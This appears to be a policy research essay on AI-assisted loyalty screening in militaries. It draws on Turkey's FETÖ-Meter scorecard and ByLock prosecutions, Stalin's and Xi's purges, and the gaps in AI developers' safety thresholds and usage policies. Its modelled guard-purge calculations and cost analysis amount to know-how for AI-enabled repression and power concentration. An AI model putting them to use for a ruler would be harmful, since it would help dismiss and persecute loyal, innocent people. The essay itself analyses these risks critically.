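The scorecard also gave points for high marks at military school, early promotion, good evaluations and posts at NATO. Babacan's *Software to identify Gülenists within the military* likewise reported that the software penalised foreign missions, rapid promotion and "conspicuous exam grades".

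There was some reasoning behind this, as the government accuses the movement of stealing exam papers and using its people in recruitment and personnel posts to promote one another. According to *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018), a report in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, investigators even looked for officers with exactly the same number of correct answers in military school exams.

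But many officers get high marks honestly. Suppose 5 per cent of officers belonged to the movement, and 60 per cent of members and 20 per cent of other officers had top marks. Then only about one in seven officers with top marks would be a member.

Other inferences were much weaker. One interviewee recalled Yaycı telling a briefing that an officer who said he had met his wife on a bus was certainly lying to hide a match arranged by the movement. Two others had heard from superiors that having a disabled child counted as evidence, on the theory that the movement forbade abortion. That claim is second-hand, but the published card did give up to 0.8 points for an unspecified "abnormality" in a person's health records.

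### Scoring one officer

A hypothetical lieutenant commander did well at school, took a master's degree at Purdue University in the United States and served at NATO. A pro-government journalist had claimed that Purdue was linked to the movement, and the card gave points for studying there. The officer married after a short engagement and had a sister with an account at Bank Asya. The table totals the points by simple addition, which is an assumption about how the card worked.

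| Fact about the officer | Lowest points | Highest points |
|---|---|---|
| High graduation grade | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Early promotion | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| High evaluations from superiors | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Two foreign language courses | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Degree from Purdue | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| NATO post | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Marriage within six months | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Sister's account at Bank Asya | 0.001 | 1.000 |
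| **Total** | **0.641** | **3.000** |

The navy's response to this officer would range from monitoring, with the lowest points for everything, to dismissal, with the highest. Even without the sister's account, the highest total would be 2.000, enough for suspension or dismissal. The officer has done nothing illegal and has no known contact with the movement.

Real dismissals rested on similar facts. One officer told Turkut and Yıldız that the navy had cited his Purdue degree, his score of 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam, his time as a military attaché and his work on sensitive projects. Another showed them a navy document that cited high grades from suspect commanders and a "suspicious marriage process".

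### How many dismissals rested on the score?

By April 2021 the armed forces had dismissed 21,650 officers since the coup attempt and were processing another 3,157 cases, according to the defence ministry. The total had reached 24,706 by November 2022 (Daily Sabah, 2022).

Sources disagree about how many officers lost their jobs because of the FETÖ-Meter. Turkut and Yıldız's report for Statewatch, *Algorithmic persecution based on massive privacy violations used to justify human rights* (2021), attributes all 20,311 dismissals up to October 2020 to it, "without exception", but the report's press release puts the number at more than 13,000. Both figures look like totals for all dismissals, whether or not the FETÖ-Meter led to them. The first matches the number of people the military had dismissed over alleged links to the Gülen movement, and the second is close to the 13,682 military staff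 whom the government dismissed by emergency decree.

The claim that every dismissal rested on the score is almost certainly wrong. The government started dismissing soldiers in July 2016, before Yaycı's unit opened. The army had a separate system, SORI, and Al-Monitor reported in March 2019 that it was only then about to join the navy in using the FETÖ-Meter. Daily Sabah's later figures show that the defence ministry approved 10,022 of the 24,706 dismissals after internal investigations, and that the rest followed law enforcement investigations.

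A more plausible estimate is that the score contributed to several thousand dismissals, at first mainly in the navy, where officials said it had identified 4,500 suspects. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish Defence Minister Akar* reports that Hulusi Akar, then the defence minister, said the algorithm had "accelerated" dismissals. Officials would have carried out the purge without the spreadsheet, but it gave them more names and a reason to act on each one.

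### Why the dismissals give no error rate

The military counted 8,651 soldiers who joined the coup attempt, a number equal to 40 per cent of the 21,650 dismissals. This does not mean that the FETÖ-Meter was right 40 per cent of the time.

If the military's count of 8,651 participants is right, at least 60 per cent of the people dismissed had not taken part. The true share was probably higher, because the count included conscripts and cadets, who would not have been among the officers dismissed.

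This still isn't an error rate for the score, because many of the dismissals had nothing to do with it. The score was meant to help the government remove secret members of the movement, including those who had stayed at home on the night of the coup attempt, so by the government's standard, dismissing such a member was correct. Nobody outside the movement has a reliable list of its members, so nobody can count how many of the dismissed officers belonged to it or how many members the system missed.

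Even a correct result by this standard might not have made Erdoğan safer, because flagging an officer who admired Gülen's sermons but would never have joined a coup counted as a success.

### How far to trust the accounts

Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former naval officers whom they found through personal contacts and other interviewees. All ten had lost their posts and moved to Europe as refugees or asylum seekers. All denied any link to the movement, but they had good reason to, since an admission could have harmed their reputations and their families in Turkey. Ten people chosen in this way cannot show how often the system made mistakes.

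Some of what they describe is nevertheless hard to dismiss. None of them faced charges of taking part in the coup attempt, and afterward the military promoted five of them or gave them important posts. They also supplied documents from their cases. The most damaging evidence, the scorecard, came from a government supporter, and the scorecard's designer confirmed it.

One interviewee had worked in Yaycı's unit for three months, entering names into the personnel database. Some people on the lists were dead, and the ranks dated from before 2016. He concluded that the system was built on older lists drawn up by officers prosecuted in the Ergenekon and Balyoz trials, two earlier cases against alleged military plotters. Daily Sabah, which calls these sham trials run by the Gülen movement, confirms that officers jailed in them staffed the unit. The people choosing the suspects therefore had a personal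 grievance against the movement. Yaycı said he had started designing the system seven or eight years before the coup attempt.

The official account describes the FETÖ-Meter as a success because it identified 4,500 suspects in the navy and 600 "secret imams", civilians said to direct the movement's members in the armed forces. But these figures count people accused, so they don't show how many were members. Daily Sabah adds that some of the officers the FETÖ-Meter identified cooperated and helped to uncover others. This is also weak evidence that it worked, because Yaycı was publicly offering officers "a safe way out" if they confessed, and an innocent officer could take the offer by naming someone else.

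### ByLock and the people wrongly listed

ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, counted for more than anything else on the scorecard. It operated from March 2014 to February 2016, and anyone could download it from app stores. The government says the movement created it for its own members. A Dutch forensic firm, Fox-IT, disputed that and found more than 100,000 downloads from Google's store alone.

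In March 2017 Turkey's intelligence service gave prosecutors a list of almost 122,000 alleged users of the ByLock app, according to Daily Sabah's *Encrypted ByLock found on 122,000 FETÖ suspects' phones* (2017). *Algorithmic persecution and unfair trials in Turkey* (2024), by Statewatch and the Arrested Lawyers Initiative, reports that more than 90,000 people have lost their jobs or been arrested over the app. Turkish courts accepted use of the app as enough evidence on its own to convict someone of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation.

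Thousands of people on the list had never used ByLock. In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that 11,480 phone numbers, equal to about 9 per cent of the names on the March list, were on the list by mistake. Other apps, including a music player and one that showed the direction of prayer, had connected the phones to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge. Many of these people had lost their jobs or been jailed before the correction.

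Other mistakes were individual. An interviewee said the records used against him showed him online in the app for 96 hours without a break, which an expert witness told the court was impossible. Another lost his job because his wife was supposedly a user, although her phone number was registered in his name. He said Yaycı told him to "prove it, if you are innocent".

ByLock also can't account for most of the suspects in the navy. Officials found about 1,500 users among the million phone numbers they checked, so at least 3,000 of the 4,500 naval suspects must have come under suspicion for other reasons.

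### How many people got their jobs back?

At first, nobody had a clear way to appeal. The courts, including the Constitutional Court, ruled that they had no power to review dismissals made by emergency decree. In 2017 the government set up an inquiry commission to hear the complaints.

By May 2021 the commission had accepted 14,072 of the 115,130 applications it had decided, or 12 per cent. When it finished in January 2023, it had accepted 17,960 of 127,292, or 14 per cent. These figures cover all public servants and some closed organisations, so the numbers for officers alone must be smaller. The commission rejected all ten officers whom Turkut and Yıldız interviewed.

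The commission's 14 per cent acceptance rate is best read as a minimum estimate of the state's mistakes, and it does not show that the other 86 per cent of applicants were guilty. The commission was not a court, and lawyers who studied it criticised its unexplained decisions and its lack of independence from the government.

### What the European Court of Human Rights has ruled

The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly rejected the reasoning behind the convictions. Its most important judgment, in September 2023, concerned Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher convicted mainly for allegedly using ByLock. The court found that Turkish judges had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt, without establishing what he knew or intended. It held that Turkey had violated his right to a fair trial, his freedom of association and the rule against punishment without law. About 8,500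 similar applications were pending at the time.

Turkey's justice minister called the ruling "unacceptable", as Euronews (2023) reported. A year later, a Turkish court tried Yalçınkaya again and upheld his conviction.

The European Court of Human Rights then applied its reasoning about ByLock to many more convictions. It ruled on 239 applications in July 2025, according to its notice *Judgment concerning Türkiye*, and on another 2,420 that December. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reported that in the December cases the court found violations of the right to a fair trial and of the rule against punishment without law.

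In May 2026 the court went further in the case of Şaban Yasak, who had supervised students in the movement's educational network. Much of the evidence against him would have fitted the FETÖ-Meter's scorecard, including his employment records, his phone contacts and a deposit of 2,000 lira at Bank Asya, all legal at the time. *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (Yeşil, 2026) explains that the court found no proof that he had known of any illegal aims. The judges split 11 to six on this point. The dissenters objected that the majority was reassessing evidence, which is normally the job of national courts.

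These rulings have cleared few people so far. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) reports that Turkish courts had reopened 1,499 cases after the four ByLock judgments of 2025. By October 2026, 24 had ended in final acquittals and the others were still pending, so it is too early to say how many convictions will stand.

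The court has also found unfair trials in cases about dismissals. In one, a public employee had lost his job over alleged links to the movement without any individual assessment, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR rules Turkey violated right to a fair trial in 3 cases*. Compensation for that case and two others totaled 8,250 euros. In January 2026 the court introduced special procedures for a possible influx of applications from dismissed officials, including military ones.

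### What the purge did to the armed forces

By November 2022 the armed forces had dismissed the equivalent of about 4 per cent of their staff at the time of the coup attempt. The losses were much heavier among generals and admirals. Akar's figures included 150 of them. The 99 whom Turkey charged in July 2016 were about a third of the total, so 150 would be about half, although some of the 150 may have reached that rank later.

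The air force soon ran short of pilots. In August 2016, about a month after the coup attempt, the government decreed that former air force pilots could return to duty. Later press estimates put the air force at fewer than one qualified pilot per fighter jet. The FETÖ-Meter cannot have caused the first shortage, because Yaycı's unit had not opened yet. Some losses were also unavoidable, because no government would have kept the pilots who bombed parliament during the coup attempt.

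The scorecard probably damaged the quality of the officer corps more than the number of dismissals suggests. Loyal officers with good grades, foreign languages and NATO experience scored higher than other loyal officers, so the false positives likely included many of the officers who were hardest to replace. In terms of the break-even ratio, each mistake did more harm than the loss of an average officer.

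The purge also unsettled the officers who remained. Yaycı held briefings to explain the criteria, and at one that lasted more than six hours, an officer told him they made no sense. The purge did serious damage, but Erdoğan could withstand it. No second coup attempt followed, and Turkey was still able to send troops into northern Syria in August 2016.

The prospect of a purge may have helped cause the coup attempt. According to Daily Sabah, the plotters are believed to have acted before a mass dismissal of officers linked to the movement, planned for August 2016. This claim suits the government because it implies that the suspicions were justified, but it also implies that preparing a purge was dangerous.

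### A crude tool in willing hands

The FETÖ-Meter was powerful because ministries handed over data on request and commanders were ready to act on the results. It needed no advanced technology. There is no sign that anyone measured its accuracy before the navy started dismissing people. Its designer explained the criteria on television, and that did not end its use.

Better software could have caught some of the mistakes. The navy accused one interviewee of holding a Bank Asya account in 2017, although the bank had closed in July 2016. A current language model could spot that contradiction in seconds, but someone would have had to ask it to check and then act on the result.

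Another case shows that evidence in an officer's favor could make little difference. According to his dismissal papers, the navy asked the intelligence service whether he and about 2,000 other officers had used ByLock. The navy filed a criminal complaint against them without waiting for the reply, then suspended and dismissed him. The intelligence service eventually reported finding no trace of the app on his phone, but the inquiry commission still rejected his application.

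## What does a wrongful purge cost a ruler, and does AI lower the cost?

A ruler who doesn't care about innocent people still loses something by removing them, because a dismissed colonel's replacement usually knows less about the job. The break-even ratio includes the loss from removing one loyal officer as a single number, *C*, without specifying its size. Stalin's purge of the Red Army and Xi Jinping's unfinished purge of China's generals give some idea of how large it is. Disloyalty means plotting in the Soviet case and a vaguer charge of weakening the party's control over the armed forces in the Chinese case.

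### How many officers the Red Army lost

Archival records show that the purge of 1937 and 1938 took fewer Soviet officers than historians once thought. Earlier estimates ran as high as 50,000 of an estimated 100,000 officers. The historian Roger Reese, in a 2014 article on HistoryNet, puts the arrests at more than 9,500 and says the purge hit at most 12.5 per cent of the officer corps, which was taking in tens of thousands of new officers at the same time. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) cites a count of 24,000 officers whom the army discharged in those two years and never took back.

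By mid-1940 almost a third of the officers who had lost both their party membership and their posts had won them back on appeal. By the end of 1941 more than a third of those arrested were free, some of them because the defence commissariat had asked for their release. The army was by then desperately short of officers, and that was probably a bigger reason for the reinstatements and releases than any concern for justice.

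Generals fared much worse. Of the 1,864 officers Zakharov and Sonin traced, the regime arrested about 58 per cent and executed at least 780. At least 117 went free without a conviction, and 95 of them returned to service.

No evidence of a real plot has emerged. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the most prominent victim, confessed under torture to being a German agent. Some historians think Stalin believed in the threat, while others think he was getting rid of possible rivals in advance. Zakharov and Sonin's model predicts that arrests in a purge aimed at a known conspiracy will follow personal connections, but these arrests did not. The arrest of an officer's superior or subordinate did little to predict his own arrest, and many of Tukhachevsky's former subordinates were spared. This indirect evidence suggests that almost all the arrested generals were false positives, if the test is whether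 they were plotting.

### Did the purge cause the defeats of 1941?

Germany invaded in June 1941 and came within 12 miles of the Kremlin. After Stalin's death, the Soviet army blamed his purge for this. Reese thinks that explanation excuses the army too easily, because the army had also grown from 1.3 million people in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941. His figures for the shortage of officers allow a comparison of the two causes.

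| Date | Officers the army was short of |
|---|---|
| Before May 1937 | about 10,000 |
| January 1938 | 39,100 |
| End of 1938 | 73,000 |
| March 1940 | 125,000 |
| June 1941 | 67,000 |

The purge could explain more than half of the first increase in the officer shortage, since the Red Army lost up to 17,664 officers to arrest or discharge between June and December 1937. After that, the army's expansion mattered more. New infantry divisions created 33,000 officers' posts in 1938, and the shortage grew by about the same number that year. Even if all 24,000 permanently discharged officers had still been serving in June 1941, the army would have been 43,000 officers short.

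The army found it harder to replace experience than to replace officers. Half of its 439,143 officers in June 1941 had served for two years or less. Most of those commissioned in 1938 and 1939 had trained for six months or less, compared with about four years for earlier recruits. Had the 24,000 missing officers still been serving, they would have made up roughly a tenth of the officers with more than two years' service.

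The army may also have lost some of its best officers. Zakharov and Sonin find that among generals of the same rank, the younger ones were more likely to be victims. They treat youth as a sign of ability, because an officer promoted on merit reaches a given rank sooner. The army promoted younger generals faster in 1941 and 1942, so in wartime it seems to have valued the kind of officer who had been more likely to be purged.

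Zakharov and Sonin admit that this evidence is correlational. Youth could also indicate ambition or good political connections, and the promotions do not show that any particular battle was lost because a general had been purged. Reese doubts that Stalin targeted his best officers, and points out that Georgy Zhukov, Ivan Konev and other capable commanders survived. But a ruler who fears a coup has a reason to remove capable people, since they would be better at carrying one out.

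The purge also damaged trust. Soldiers who had read for years about traitors in uniform were more willing to believe that their own commander was one. Reese concludes that purge and expansion together crippled the army's leadership. Expansion made the loss of each colonel more damaging, because the army quickly had far more regiments to command and lieutenants to train.

Stalin stayed in power until he died in 1953. The Soviet population suffered most of the harm from the purge, although he came close to suffering for it too in the autumn of 1941.

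### China's generals since 2023

Xi began his current round of military purges around 2023. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and 65 more missing from meetings they should have attended. The two groups include 41 of the 47 people who held the rank of full general in that period. Absence does not prove a purge, but one theatre commander who disappeared and then resurfaced still lost his post.

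The most senior victim is Zhang Youxia, Xi's deputy on the Central Military Commission and the son of a close friend of Xi's father. On 21 September 2026 the party expelled him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, for "serious discipline and law violations", according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). In October the party's Central Committee ratified the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including Zhang and Liu (Morris, M’Ba and Ho, *PLA Watch #27*, 2026).

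Replacing purged commanders is slow. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found in August that new generals had taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts. Five of the seven seats on China's Central Military Commission were empty in September. The security scholar James Char told The Straits Times in *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) that he did not expect Xi to fill them before the party congress in late 2027.

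The stated grounds for the purges have moved from corruption towards politics. Early cases concerned bribery in buying equipment for the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. The military's official newspaper later accused Zhang and Liu of "political and corruption problems" that undermined the party's absolute leadership over the military. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection from the Washington think tank CSIS, the political scientist Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge a red herring, because everyone near the top of the Chinese military has taken, paid or tolerated bribes. He thinks Xi saw Zhang either as a threat or as too slow in preparing for war, which Xi may have taken for disloyalty. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the removals were mistakes, even by Xi's own standard.

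### Has the purge weakened China's armed forces?

Most analysts think the purge has weakened the Chinese military for now. M. Taylor Fravel, in the CSIS collection, calculates that purges or disappearances have affected about 52 per cent of the 176 top posts. The purge has also removed more than a third of the officers from whom Xi must choose his next senior commanders, and officers usually spend three to five years in a grade before they can be promoted. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (*Peace Disease*, 2026) also expect the loss of operational commanders to reduce combat effectiveness, but cannot tell whether Xi is choosing replacements for their skill or their loyalty.

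Lin and colleagues looked for signs of this in the military's activity. In 2024 it launched large exercises within three or four days of a Taiwanese action that Beijing disliked. In 2025, with several commanders gone, the delays were 19 and 12 days. The first of the 2025 drills was badly organised, and the military announced its name only on the second day. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. But total Chinese military activity rose in 2025, and the December exercise, held soon after Xi appointed a new regional commander, went much better. Four exercises around Taiwan are too few to prove much, and the delays may have had political causes. Still, the pattern suggests that deputies can keep routine operations going but struggle to plan complicated ones.

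Joel Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, expects the disruption from Xi's purge to be temporary. He thinks Xi can now promote officers who are better educated and more comfortable with technology than the people they replace, which could make the armed forces more dangerous by the 2030s. The former Chinese defence official Tian Shichen told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers makes the forces stronger. John Culver of the Brookings Institution expects readiness to suffer for several years but thinks Xi is gaining an army that would obey him in another crisis like Tiananmen.

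That could be worthwhile for Xi, because the same purge does much less harm if the ruler can choose when the fighting starts. Xi can postpone a war over Taiwan until his new generals are ready, whereas Stalin could not choose the date of the German invasion.

A wrongful purge may also worsen the ruler's decisions. Christensen argues that if Zhang was purged for expressing honest doubts about being ready for war by 2027, his successors will report only good news. Wuthnow adds that new generals may be too weak to argue when Xi is overconfident. A purge might then lead, years later, to a war that a better-informed ruler would have avoided.

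### Officials who stop taking risks

Fear of investigation also slows civilian government, because even a completely honest official is safer leaving permits unsigned. Suppose each permit has a 1 in 200 chance of later giving inspectors a reason to investigate the official who signed it. An official who signs 100 permits a year then has about a 39 per cent chance of being investigated, compared with about 10 per cent for one who signs 20.

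*The accountability dilemma in mass purges*, published in the Journal of Theoretical Politics in March 2026, starts from this kind of damage, observing that large anti-corruption campaigns often lead to inefficient bureaucracies and economic decline, as in China and Vietnam. Economies slow for many other reasons, so the observation does not show how much of the decline a purge causes. When China's Communist Party promised still tighter discipline in October 2026, analysts warned that it might slow local initiative (Loo 2026, *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*).

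The evidence about appointments is firmer. Li and Manion (2022), in *The Decline of Factions*, studied how provincial party bosses in China chose the party secretaries of 333 prefectures between 2013 and 2017. During Xi's anti-corruption campaign, a boss who promoted his own protégés risked appearing to build a faction. For each additional senior official purged in a province, the chance that the boss would promote a protégé fell by 2.5 percentage points, when the average chance of promotion was only about 8 per cent. Smaller crackdowns between 2008 and 2012 had no such effect.

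Bosses were passing over the candidates whose abilities they knew best. This partly benefits the ruler, because it weakens networks that could challenge the centre. A timid administration seriously hurts a ruler who wants growth, but it may suit one who mainly wants to avoid being overthrown.

### Letting AI do the work of the people removed

AI could reduce *C* by doing some of a dismissed officer's job. In the army example, the purge was worthwhile when missing a defector did the ruler more than 5.5 times as much harm as losing a loyal officer. If AI took over half of each lost officer's work, and *C* fell in proportion, that threshold would fall to 2.75 times the original *C*. If AI took over nine-tenths, it would fall to 0.55 times. A ruler who feared defectors much less would then go ahead with the purge, even though the test was no more accurate.

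The effect is weaker if AI also takes over the officers' power to do harm. A colonel who only checks plans drawn up by software may be easier to replace, but he is also less useful to a plot. If both *L*, the harm from a missed defector, and *C* fell by half, the ruler's decision would not change. The most dangerous combination is AI doing the paperwork while officers still control the troops, because dismissing an officer then does the ruler little harm, while keeping a disloyal one remains as risky as ever. A state is likely to reach this combination first, long before the full automation that worries Forethought.

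AI can most easily take over desk work, such as drafting supply plans, comparing reports and processing permits that frightened officials would rather not handle. It might have helped China's depleted joint staff plan its exercises, but the staff also had to settle arguments between the services and negotiate with Russian officers. Those tasks require authority as well as competence, and Lin and colleagues doubt that acting commanders have enough of either to handle a sudden crisis.

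Other posts are much harder to fill. Software could have drawn up timetables for the Red Army, but in 1940 its personnel chief also wanted 980,000 more sergeants to lead squads. Turkey had a similar shortage of pilots after its own purge. Drones and other unmanned weapons may gradually reduce the need for such people. Morris and colleagues report that China reorganised several military colleges in October 2026, creating some that specialise in unmanned and intelligent systems. But armies still need people to operate and repair these weapons, and training those people takes years.

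AI is also a poor way for a ruler to learn the true state of the army when generals are too timid to report it. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records among the Chinese military's problems, and a system trained on those records would give the ruler the same falsely favourable picture.

### Cheaper investigations

Security services have too few investigators to handle every case properly. In China, investigating a senior officer often takes months and sometimes a year. If two investigators needed six months for each of the 585 flagged officers, the service would need 585 years of investigators' working time. AI can read an officer's file for a few dollars, so investigators could concentrate on the few cases that require new evidence.

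A faster review would help a ruler who wants to keep good officers. The Red Army never took back 24,000 of the officers it dismissed. If that figure excludes the roughly one-third who were reinstated, about 12,000 returned. If each of them was away for only a year, the army would have lost 12,000 years of service to dismissals it later reversed. A review that took a week would have saved nearly all of that time.

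A quick review might also make a ruler more willing to suspend people before investigating them. And a quick review saves nobody if the service never clears anyone. Of the 35 full generals and admirals whom Xi promoted from 2020 on, 32 appear to have come under investigation, and 29 of them had been purged or had gone missing by February 2026.

### Watching people instead of dismissing them

A ruler can purge someone by demoting them. In *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, Matthews separates two decisions. The ruler first chooses whether to demote or expel someone, and then, after an expulsion, whether to punish them as well. Demotion frightens other members of the elite less than execution does, although some may see mercy as weakness.

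AI lets a ruler watch all 585 flagged officers continuously, which harms the ruler less than demoting them would. A ruler can also quietly block their promotions or move them away from important units. The table adds these responses to the earlier example of transfers, again using invented figures for how much each harms the ruler and how much harm it prevents.

| Response to a flag | Cost for each loyal officer, compared with dismissal | Share of a defector's harm prevented | Break-even ratio, base rate 1% | Break-even ratio, base rate 0.1% |
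|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 100% | 100% | 5.5 | 55.5 |
| Transfer | 10% | 50% | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Blocked promotion | 5% | 30% | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| Closer watching | 1% | 20% | 0.3 | 2.8 |

At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, about 98 per cent of those flagged are loyal. Dismissing them all makes sense only to a very frightened ruler, but almost any ruler who worries at all about defection has reason to watch them. A low predictive value is therefore a much weaker objection to a test when the penalty is mild. Watching also gathers more evidence and can be reversed, whereas the 780 executed generals could not return to the Red Army in 1941.

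Mild measures also do harm. Reese notes that frequent transfers between Soviet units undermined cohesion among their leaders, because officers kept arriving where they knew nobody. A loyal major who is never promoted may leave the army, and if nobody tells him about his loyalty score, he can't challenge it. Thousands of such decisions could drain an army of talent even if nobody considered them a purge.

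Measures milder than prison or execution may fail against the rivals a ruler fears most. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, studied elites in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. They argue that a powerful rival who is dismissed or exiled can still mobilize his supporters, while executing him may provoke them. They found moderate evidence that rulers tend to imprison purged members of the regime's founding generation, who are usually the most dangerous. A ruler with AI might therefore only monitor large numbers of junior officers, but still imprison a few generals on equally weak evidence.

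### Whoever controls the scores

Purges give power to the people who supply the names. Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, gave Stalin a list of some 300 officers to repress. Voroshilov was trying to win an argument with Tukhachevsky's group, who wanted tanks and aircraft at the expense of cavalry. In China, General Zhang Shengmin led the recent purges and has now joined the Politburo (Wright 2026, *China's Military Purges Accelerate*), where he is the only serving general.

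A ruler can also purge the purgers. Stalin replaced Yezhov with Lavrenti Beria, and Yezhov was arrested. Purging them is harder when their power lies in software that only a few people understand. An engineer who can alter the scores could protect plotters or have loyal officers removed from the units that guard the ruler. The ruler could hire a second team to check the first, but would then have to decide which team to believe. If AI has also replaced many of the staff, the few people who run it can do far more damage than any officer they helped to dismiss.

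Foreign enemies could exploit the same weakness. The historian Robert Conquest believed that German intelligence may have framed Tukhachevsky by leaking documents to Stalin. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States attack Chinese military networks in wartime, partly to create distrust between commanders and the party's political officers. An enemy who broke into a loyalty scoring system might get the ruler to remove his best generals by adding a few foreign payments to their records, without having to forge a convincing document.

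## Where should a capability threshold for AI loyalty screening be set?

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level, called a capability threshold. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many of the promises as "if-then commitments", under which a developer must respond in a way it has set out in advance if a model can do something dangerous.

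In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers first check whether a model could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If it could, they check whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy.

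A threshold for loyalty screening could work the same way. Evaluators would measure how well a model picks out disloyal staff, and the developer would restrict the model once it did this well enough to be dangerous. It is hard to decide what level of performance would be dangerous.

### Do existing rules cover loyalty screening?

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers loyalty screening or a ruler's seizure of power. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Other companies' lists are similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss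 of control. Amazon's thresholds, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

Gaps in company policies can carry over into law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. California's law, as passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. A purge that dismisses people one by one does not fit that definition. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and this exemption would cover most screening of officers.

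The EU's code of practice for AI developers comes a little closer. METR (2025) wrote a sample safety framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on that code, and included concentration of power among the risks to review. But a developer could review this risk without setting a threshold for it, or could set a very high one. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for cases in which most people in the world suffer a severe and lasting loss of power, so a ruler's purge of one army would fall far short.

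Usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, are more relevant. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, bans scoring people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent" and tracking people's communications or associations without consent. When AI advises on dismissing a worker, the policy requires a qualified person to review the advice and someone to tell the worker that AI was involved.

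Together these rules prohibit most of what a loyalty screener would do, but they depend heavily on consent. An army could make every officer sign a consent form and dismiss anyone who refused. The policy also lets Anthropic agree to different limits with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate.

### A guard of 200 with four disloyal members

Suppose a ruler has a guard of 200 soldiers, four of whom are disloyal, meaning they would join a plot. An AI test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 84 per cent specificity flags, on average, 3.2 of the four disloyal guards and about 31 of the 196 loyal ones. If the ruler dismisses everyone flagged, more than 90 per cent of the dismissals are wrongful.

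The test flags about ten loyal guards for each disloyal one, so the purge benefits the ruler if missing a plotter would do more than ten times as much harm as losing a loyal guard. A ruler could easily believe this of armed guards who stand close by. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, for example, shot and killed her in 1984.

If the test detects each disloyal guard independently of the others, the chance that it flags all four is

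0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If the ruler dismissed 35 guards at random instead, the chance of removing all four would be

(35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.0008

The test gives the ruler a 41 per cent chance of removing every plotter, compared with about 0.1 per cent without it. To get a 41 per cent chance by picking at random, the ruler would have to dismiss about 160 of the 200 guards.

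If a plot needs at least two people inside the guard, the ruler only has to remove three of the four. The test achieves this 82 per cent of the time, and random dismissal less than 2 per cent.

The 41 per cent figure assumes that the four detections are independent, which may not be true. If the four write to one another, finding one may expose the rest, or a careful habit they share may hide them all. With the same sensitivity, the chance of flagging all four could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. The ruler also has to fill the vacancies. If 2 per cent of the new guards are disloyal, as in the original unit, the chance that the whole guard ends up loyal falls from 41 to about 20 per cent.

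### Why predictive value would raise the alarm too late

Evaluators would raise the alarm too late if they waited until at least half of the people a test flags are disloyal, even though a test that is usually wrong seems unfit for use. At a sensitivity of 80 per cent, the guards' test would not meet this standard until its specificity reached about 98.4 per cent. On the bell-curve model, its accuracy index would have to rise from 0.90 to about 0.98. By then, a ruler who dismissed the 35 guards with the highest scores would have about a 90 per cent chance of removing all four plotters.

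The table shows what happens when the ruler always dismisses 35 guards but the test improves.

| Accuracy index | Disloyal guards removed, on average | Share of dismissals that are wrongful | Chance of removing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 0.7 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 1.1 | 97% | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 1.7 | 95% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2.4 | 93% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 91% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 89% | 96% |

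The share of dismissals that are wrongful barely changes because only four guards are disloyal. Even with a perfect test, a ruler who insisted on dismissing 35 people would dismiss 31 loyal ones. Anyone tracking only that share would miss the rise in the ruler's chance of removing every plotter, from almost zero to near certainty.

Ranking tests by predictive value can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose the security service raises the cut-off until the test flags only 20 per cent of disloyal guards and 0.4 per cent of loyal ones. About half of those flagged are now disloyal, so the test would cross a threshold based on predictive value. But the ruler's chance of removing all four plotters drops to 0.2 per cent.

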